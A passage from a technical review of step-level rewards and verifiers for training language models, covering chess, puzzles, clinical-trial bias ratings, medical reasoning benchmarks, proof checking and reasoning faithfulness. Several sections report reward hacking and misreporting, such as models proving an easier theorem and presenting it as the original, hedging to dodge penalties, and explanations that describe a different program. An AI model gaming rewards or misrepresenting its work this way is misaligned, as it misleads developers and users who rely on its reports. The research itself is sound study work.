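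| Format, then outcome and step rewards | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Step rewards again improved the reasoning far more than the answers. Outcome rewards slightly improved the calculations here, although according to the paper's abstract they made the calculations worse. The calculations did get worse in a second experiment with the base version of the same model, from 0.669 to 0.618.

Only the outcome reward penalizes choosing the wrong operation, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division, because the equation itself is still correct.

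### What the fixed format costs

The format makes extraction very reliable. Only 0.2% of responses from the Qwen3-8B model trained with step rewards broke the format. Format training doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. With outcome rewards, Qwen3-8B found the best move 53.4% of the time with format training and 50.7% without it. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned nothing without the format and reached 51.4% with it. However, the format examples also contain Stockfish's analysis, so the models may have benefited from the chess knowledge. On GSM8K, accuracy was 76.0% with or without format training.

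The models become somewhat dependent on the prompt. When a new prompt allowed free-form reasoning, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.4% for the model trained with step rewards and from 51.8% to 47.7% for the outcome-trained model. Kim and colleagues conclude that step rewards made the model more robust, but its accuracy fell slightly more than the outcome-trained model's.

Checking slightly increases the time per training update, from 610 to about 630 seconds. This excludes the time Stockfish took to analyse all the positions beforehand.

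The larger drawback is probably that the format leaves out some reasoning. A strong chess player might explain that a bishop is trapped or that an attack will come too late, and the verifier has no category for either claim. Each new domain also needs its own format and parser, which are hard to design when useful arguments don't follow a common pattern.

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also uses a separate checker for each domain, and gives no process reward when the checker returns nothing. Since its scores run from 0 to 1, a model can't gain by hiding a doubtful claim. But a sound step also earns nothing if the checker doesn't recognise its form.

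### Labelling moves instead of claims

Extracting steps is simpler still when each move counts as one step. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for three puzzles. A solver identifies the moves it rates best. Each move the model makes scores 1 if it is among these, 0 if it is another legal move and −1 if it is illegal. The reasoning before the move gets no label.

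What a label means depends on the puzzle:

- In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the best moves are those that begin a shortest solution. A move that leads to a longer solution gets 0, as does one that makes the puzzle unsolvable.
- In Sudoku, a wrong digit gets −1. A correct digit gets 1 only if it fills one of the easiest cells to deduce, so the label also includes a preference about the order of work.
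- In Minesweeper, the program counts the mine layouts that fit the visible clues. If no square is certain, it prefers the least risky guess, which may still hit a mine. The program itself wins only 78.6% of games.

The Minesweeper check is practical partly because the boards are small. A 5 × 5 board with five mines has 53,130 possible layouts, few enough to list. Larger boards need more efficient methods or estimates.

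With these labels, Qwen3-4B solved 28.4% of Sokoban puzzles, 80.6% of Sudokus and 32.6% of Minesweeper boards, compared with 12.2%, 29.0% and 4.2% with outcome rewards. The labels account for only part of the difference, because Yuan and colleagues also had the model propose four moves at each turn and played one of the highest-scoring ones. Without this selection and a related change to the training algorithm, the model solved 22.6% of Sokoban puzzles.

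They also tested how much label errors matter by randomly swapping the labels 1 and 0 on legal Sokoban moves. Swapping 20% of the labels cut the success rate from 28.4% to 14.6%, close to the result with outcome rewards. Swapping 40% gave 16.8%, so the exact figures are noisy, but a 20% error rate removed most of the benefit.

### Assessing clinical trials by explicit rules

Some professional judgements follow written decision rules. Before combining the results of several clinical trials, medical reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) trains a model to make these assessments through a fixed series of questions.

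For bias from randomization, the model answers four questions, and the first of these rules that applies gives the rating:

| Answer | Risk |
|---|---|
| The report doesn't describe the randomization | Moderate |
| The method wasn't random | High |
| Somebody could have predicted the next assignment | Moderate |
| An imbalance between the groups at the start is likely | High |
| None of these | Low |

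Because of the order, a trial with unbalanced groups gets "high", but oddly, it gets "moderate" if its assignments were also predictable. A verifier would enforce this rule strictly even though it isn't sensible.

The rules determine which questions the model must answer, which answers it may give, and which rating follows from them, but not the answers themselves. Somebody has to read the paper to find out whether a trial reported its randomization method. Other questions, such as whether missing data probably biased the result, require more judgement, and careful reviewers could disagree about them.

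Pronesti and colleagues needed a reference answer to every question, so they gave Llama 3.1 405B each trial's expert rating and had it write a series of answers to justify that rating. Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of these series and judged 96.7% of the answers correct. The check was small, and because the model had been given the rating, it may have produced answers that lead to that rating instead of those that the trial's paper best supports.

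The reward adds up points for naming the right question, giving the reference answer and reaching the expert rating. The comparison follows fixed rules, but the step labels are in effect another model's reading of the trial. This table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's final ratings on three test sets:

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
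| None | 32.9% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| Outcome rewards | 81.5% | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| Outcome and step rewards | 87.9% | 65.2% | 60.7% |

Step rewards raised scores on all three sets by 2 to 6 points. Scores are much higher on CochraneForest than on the other two, possibly because it overlaps with the training data, which the paper describes as built from CochraneForest and an extension of it. Rewarding only the names of the questions gave 83.1% on that set, so most of the gain came from the reference answers.

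Pronesti and colleagues also tried step rewards from learned judges, which gave 78.2% and 76.8% on CochraneForest. They write that these judges improved substantially on outcome rewards alone, but their own table gives 81.5% for outcome rewards alone, which is higher than both. They also report that after training with step rewards, the model's final rating followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 36% to 51% for larger untrained models. They don't compare this with the outcome-trained model, so the result doesn't show how much the step rewards contributed.

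### When a program applies the rules

In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate mistakes in reading the evidence from mistakes in applying the rules, which come from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes medical reviews. They tested ten models on a more detailed version of the task, with 22 questions in five areas of bias.

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified which follow-up questions applied 98.9% of the time, and its rating for an area matched the one implied by its own answers 87.6% of the time. But only 45.1% of its complete assessments followed all the rules. Small error rates add up across areas, so if each of five ratings had an independent 87.6% chance of being consistent, all five would be consistent in only about 52% of assessments.

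A program can remove these mistakes by calculating the ratings from the model's answers. This raised agreement with the experts' ratings from 67.9% to 70.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 34.9% to 58.4% for Qwen3 32B. Across the eight models compared, agreement ranged from 51% to 71%, so at least 29% of the ratings still differed from the experts', even though the program applied the encoded rules correctly. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the models' answers, although experts can also depart from the rating that Cochrane's rules propose.

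The encoded rules can also be incomplete. Huang and colleagues set a trial's overall risk equal to the worst rating in any area. They classify one Gemini assessment as a violation because it rated four areas "some concerns" and the whole trial "high". But they also note that Cochrane's rules permit a higher overall rating when several areas raise concerns, so Gemini's rating may have been allowed.

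For training on this task, expert answers to the individual questions would probably improve the labels more than stricter checks of the final rating. But collecting those answers would require much of the human work that symbolic verifiers are supposed to save.

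## Tasks without formal definitions

Assessments of clinical trials at least follow written rules. Many other tasks depend on terms that have no formal definition, so a symbolic verifier can check only part of the reasoning, or none of it.

### Four obstacles

Some terms have no exact definition. If a doctor writes that a patient has "mild symptoms", a translator can turn this into the Lean statement `Mild patient`. The translation is accurate, but Lean can't prove or refute it until somebody defines which patients count as mild, and a translator that supplies this definition is making a medical decision.

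Other terms have several competing definitions. In a negligence case, one lawyer may define "reasonable care" as the usual practice of the profession, while another defines it as every precaution worth its cost. Even if both definitions were made more precise, the same step might be correct under one and incorrect under the other. A better translator could write out both versions but could not choose between them. Mathematicians settle the similar question about arccot by stating a convention, but in court the choice of definition may decide the case.

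The statement "her blood potassium is normal" is easy to formalize once a laboratory has set a normal range, but whether it is true depends on the patient's blood. A verifier can compare a recorded value with the range, but even with an accurate formalization it can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran or detect that two samples were swapped.

Finally, new facts can overturn a sensible inference. "She has a bacterial infection that amoxicillin treats, so she should take amoxicillin" is good advice until her record shows a penicillin allergy. Adding premises never invalidates an entailment, however. If premises P entail Q, then P together with any further premise R also entails Q, because any counterexample to the second entailment would also be a counterexample to the first. To make the advice valid, a translator would have to list every exception, and the list has no natural end.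 Logicians have developed systems in which a conclusion holds unless a known exception applies, but someone still has to supply the exceptions.

### A treatment recommendation, step by step

Suppose an invented guideline offers a drug to adults with mild symptoms that began at most five days ago. The dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The patient is 48, weighs 60 kg, has had a fever for three days and gets breathless on the stairs. A model writes six steps:

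| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She is 48 and fell ill three days ago, so she meets the limits on age and timing. | Proved | 48 ≥ 18 and 3 ≤ 5 |
| 2. She gets breathless only on the stairs, so her symptoms are mild. | Undecided | "Mild" has no definition |
| 3. She therefore qualifies for the drug. | Proved if step 2 is true | All three conditions then hold |
| 4. Her kidneys are working normally. | Undecided | Her record contains no test result |
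| 5. At 5 mg per kilogram, her dose is 300 mg. | Proved | 5 × 60 = 300 |
| 6. She should take 300 mg today. | Undecided | An allergy or another drug could rule it out |

The label for step 3 depends on how the verifier treats step 2. In logical form, the rule is:

eligible ↔ (age ≥ 18) ∧ (days ≤ 5) ∧ mild

A solver can prove that she qualifies only if "mild" is among the premises; otherwise it finds a counterexample in which her symptoms aren't mild. A verifier that accepts step 2 as a premise will therefore label step 3 "correct" even if the patient is dangerously ill. If the verifier leaves step 2 out, it can label only steps 1 and 5. The safest label for step 3 is "correct if step 2 is correct".

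### What partial labels teach

If a developer trains a reward model on these labels, the undecided steps add nothing to the loss. The model will still score every step, and its score for "her symptoms are mild" will come from what it learned about arithmetic and eligibility rules. More data of the same kind won't help, because the steps that need judgement will always be unlabelled. A test set labelled in the same way won't reveal the problem either.

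The effect on a model trained with these labels depends on how the reward combines them. Suppose the model earns one point for each proved step, including step 3, and nothing for an undecided one. The recommendation above earns three points. A more careful model might decide that breathlessness on the stairs is not mild, conclude that the patient doesn't qualify, and send her to hospital. It would earn only two points, one for checking her age and timing and one for applying the rule. Training would favour the reading that leads to more calculations, whether or not that reading is right.

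Averaging over the labelled steps would give both responses the same reward. But a model that might get the arithmetic wrong could then avoid lowering its average by writing "the usual dose" instead of "300 mg".

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning that rewards responses for passing an incomplete check. If the verifier accepts a fraction p of responses, and a fraction q of those are wrong, then p(1 − q) of all responses are both accepted and correct. Suppose training raises p from 50% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward goes up, but the share of responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 35%.

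They prove that no one can detect this from the training record alone, because a wrong response that passes leaves the same record as a correct one. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing some accepted responses and adding the resulting correctness labels reduced the errors and increased the share of correct responses. Their analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. The analysis applies to partial labelling if a response passes whenever its checkable steps pass. A developer who labels only those steps should therefore have people audit a sample of the remaining steps.

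### Step labels from physicians

People or models could also label every step that a symbolic verifier can't check. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, physicians reviewed labels that a program had proposed for steps of medical reasoning. The benchmark has 6,500 questions for evaluation and 6,870 for training, each with one correct solution and one containing errors.

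The questions come from seven existing collections. Experts wrote the reasoning for one collection, and models wrote it for the rest. Models then planted 14 types of error, such as changing a dose, deleting a safety check or inventing a test result. After a program confirmed which steps had changed, 86 physicians reviewed the solutions, and a second physician checked nearly all the reviews.

Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it. They discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because a correction didn't get this agreement. The rule catches physicians' mistakes, but it also removes questions where the physician was right and the models were wrong, so the remaining questions are probably easier for models than the full set would have been.

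To measure reliability, two physicians independently reviewed each of 1,000 solutions based on expert-written reasoning. They agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 step labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.69:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the physicians agreed much more often than chance. They still disagreed on about 15% of steps, even though most of the errors had been planted. The true disagreement may be higher, because both physicians saw the same proposed labels and could accept them. The sample also contains none of the solutions based on model-written reasoning.

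The review did improve the labels. Without it, a reward model based on Qwen3-8B found 70.1% of the wrong steps instead of 76.7%, and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of fully correct solutions instead of 2.1%. Its success depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|
| Wrong number or dose | 97.5% |
| Dismissing valid alternatives | 96.8% |
| Invented patient information | 86.4% |
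| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The reward model performed worst on omissions, such as recommending a scan with contrast dye without first checking the patient's kidneys. A symbolic verifier would also do poorly on these unless somebody had listed the prerequisites in advance. Dismissing alternatives has no formal definition, yet the reward model detected nearly every case, which may be because phrases such as "the only option" make the error easy to recognise.

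Another experiment suggests that the reward model relies heavily on such clues. Zheng and colleagues replaced each patient's case with an unrelated one and left the reasoning unchanged. The reward model gave the same label as before to 96.7% of the steps, and to 96.6% of those that were wrong because they ignored the patient's circumstances. The reasoning usually repeats facts about the original patient, so a verifier can detect some errors without reading the case. But a verifier that compared the reasoning with the case should have changed its labels far more often.

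Physicians can label reasoning steps that formal methods can't, but a verifier trained on those labels may not learn to rely on the evidence the physicians used. When the reward model alone chose among 64 answers to a medical question, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six tests.

### Replacing a vague term with a narrower one

A developer could define "mild" as a blood oxygen level of at least 94%. Step 2 would then depend on a measurement, so a verifier could label it exactly. But the label would no longer show whether the patient's symptoms are mild, since someone with a level of 95% can be very ill.

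Substitutes like this are common and often useful. For example, a speed limit is much easier to enforce than a duty to drive safely. Experts can assess whether a substitute is good enough by judging a sample of cases without knowing the rule's results.

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng and colleagues graded the severity of each error with a formula based on how much of the reasoning it disrupted and how important the affected step was for safety. The formula put 97.3% of the evaluation solutions in the top two of four grades, so the grades barely distinguish between them. Zheng and colleagues also note that the grades don't measure clinical harm.

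As with program specifications, people should choose the formal substitute for a vague term before training begins, because a model may choose one that is too easy to satisfy. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that models sometimes proved an easier theorem and presented it as the original. If models do this with exact statements, they will have even more room to do it with vague terms such as "mild".

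### Transfer from mathematics to medicine

Another hope is that a verifier trained where labels are easy to get will also work where they aren't. FOVER's gains on unfamiliar tasks gave this some support, though practice at judging steps could explain part of them. Zheng and colleagues tested verifiers trained on mathematics on their medical solutions, after confirming that each could reproduce its published scores on ProcessBench:

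| Verifier | Wrong steps found | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 4.7% | 99.7% |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | 5.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge | 79.0% | 74.3% |

The RLHFlow verifier flagged 5.5% of the wrong steps and 5.3% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Even the best of the three mathematical verifiers missed more than two-thirds of the errors. These results are a reason not to assume that skill in checking mathematics carries over to medicine, though they don't directly test training on formal domains, because none of the three verifiers learned from symbolic labels.

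Transfer in the other direction worked better. Medical training raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score on ProcessBench from 10.8 to 55.3, close to the 56.5 of a verifier trained on PRM800K. Some of this gain must come from learning to give verdicts in the required form. A Llama model with the same training scored only 25.2, although it did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on the medical test.

### Training a verifier without a formal one

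*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier model to check proofs written in ordinary language, without a proof assistant. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and predicts the score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the prediction is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

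With this reward alone, a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing problems that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without lowering the accuracy of the scores. However, the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so some of the improvement may reflect the verifier learning to satisfy it.

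The verifier then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If a proof scores 0, the model gets 0.24 for accurately describing the proof's flaws and nothing for rating it as perfect.

For new proofs, the system labelled its own training data. It ran several analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check any reported problems. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1. Ambiguous proofs went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

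The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own verifier.

This is strong evidence that developers can train a useful proof checker without a symbolic verifier. But the method scores whole proofs rather than steps, and it began with expert scores. It also relies on mathematicians largely agreeing about what makes a proof valid. A similar system for identifying "mild symptoms" would learn the judgement of whichever physicians supplied the first scores.

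In the automatic process, a flawed proof is labelled 1 if every analysis misses the error, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept the same mistake. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) is stricter and accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. This helps if the checks miss different errors, but it can also reject more correct proofs. If each check independently rejected 5% of correct proofs, only 66% of them would pass all eight.

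Labels have a weaker basis outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues point out that for creative writing and open-ended questions, where several answers may be good, a trained judge model's score is only a proxy for what people want.

### Whether a step matters

A reliable validity label doesn't show how much a step contributed. In a formal proof, researchers can test a step's logical importance by removing it and checking whether the verifier still accepts the rest. This test doesn't measure how much a written step affects a model's answer.

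Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure this effect with rollouts in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They run 50 continuations from each point in a solution and record the share that reach the model's original answer. A step's importance is the change in this share when the step is added. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on the share. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

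Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare and hard to identify from the text. Capable language models identified them better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the limit set by measurement noise. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, but not on those with right answers.

A step with no measured effect can still be essential. In the prime-number solution, the answer depends on checking that 97 is prime. If every continuation would include that check even without the step, the step's measured importance is zero. Similarly, Du and colleagues go too far when they describe problems with a high success rate from the first step as effectively solved before the response begins, because the model may still need the reasoning in the continuations.

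Deleting steps has the opposite problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that a model could often recover the right answer after losing an important step, because other steps contained the same information.

### Whether the text reflects the model's reasoning

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to the annotation guidelines in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), faithful reasoning may contain factual or logical errors. The claim that 91 is divisible by 3 could be an accurate record of the model's mistake, while a flawless proof could be a justification written after the model had settled on its answer. A validity label therefore doesn't show whether reasoning is faithful.

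In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off at each point and measured how likely the model was to give the same final answer. If that probability is already close to its final value before the reasoning starts, the reasoning has little influence on the answer. They also tested whether the reasoning was sufficient, meaning that another model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

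Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks. The influence of the reasoning decreased on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency decreased on 17. On tasks where both measures were very low after training, models trained to answer immediately did about five percentage points better on average than models trained to reason first. On the other tasks, models trained to reason first did 18 points better. Outcome rewards can therefore leave a model writing reasoning that it doesn't need.

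On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, training on 64 examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both measures and accuracy. Adding either measure to the reward also helped without reducing accuracy. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so these rewards would complement step labels rather than replace them.

It is harder to tell when a model has settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

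Later work warns that a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, may predict the answer before the model has decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the probe may be detecting a candidate answer the model is about to write. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model would actually give usually became stable and correct only near the end of its reasoning.

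*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tried to tie explanations to a verifier by training on internal states. Its small models write an explanation followed by a claim that a program can check. An extra classifier predicts the verifier's result from the model's internal states during the explanation, and its errors count towards the model's training loss.

In an experiment with Lean proofs, the classifier was 100% accurate at predicting whether Lean had accepted a proof, compared with about 50% without the extra training. But when Ananthula and Kumarappan paired broken proofs with explanations that described them as sound, the predictions of a classifier reading the explanations matched the explanation every time, because it had learned to recognise the claim in the text rather than to check the proof.

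The gap was clearest for code. The classifier recovered 98.6% of the verified facts about each program, but the explanations often described a different program. For selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, the model stated the correct running time in its formal claim but wrote in its explanation that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass".

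The training data made this failure likely because it deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary models write unfaithful explanations. It shows that a model can make a correct claim and have the right information in its internal states, yet still write an incorrect explanation. Increasing the weight of the classifier's loss up to 10,000-fold did not improve the text, because that loss doesn't score the text.

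Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using reinforcement learning to reward claims that the verifier confirms. In the selection-sort example, however, the formal claims were already correct, so the model would get the full reward without changing its explanation.
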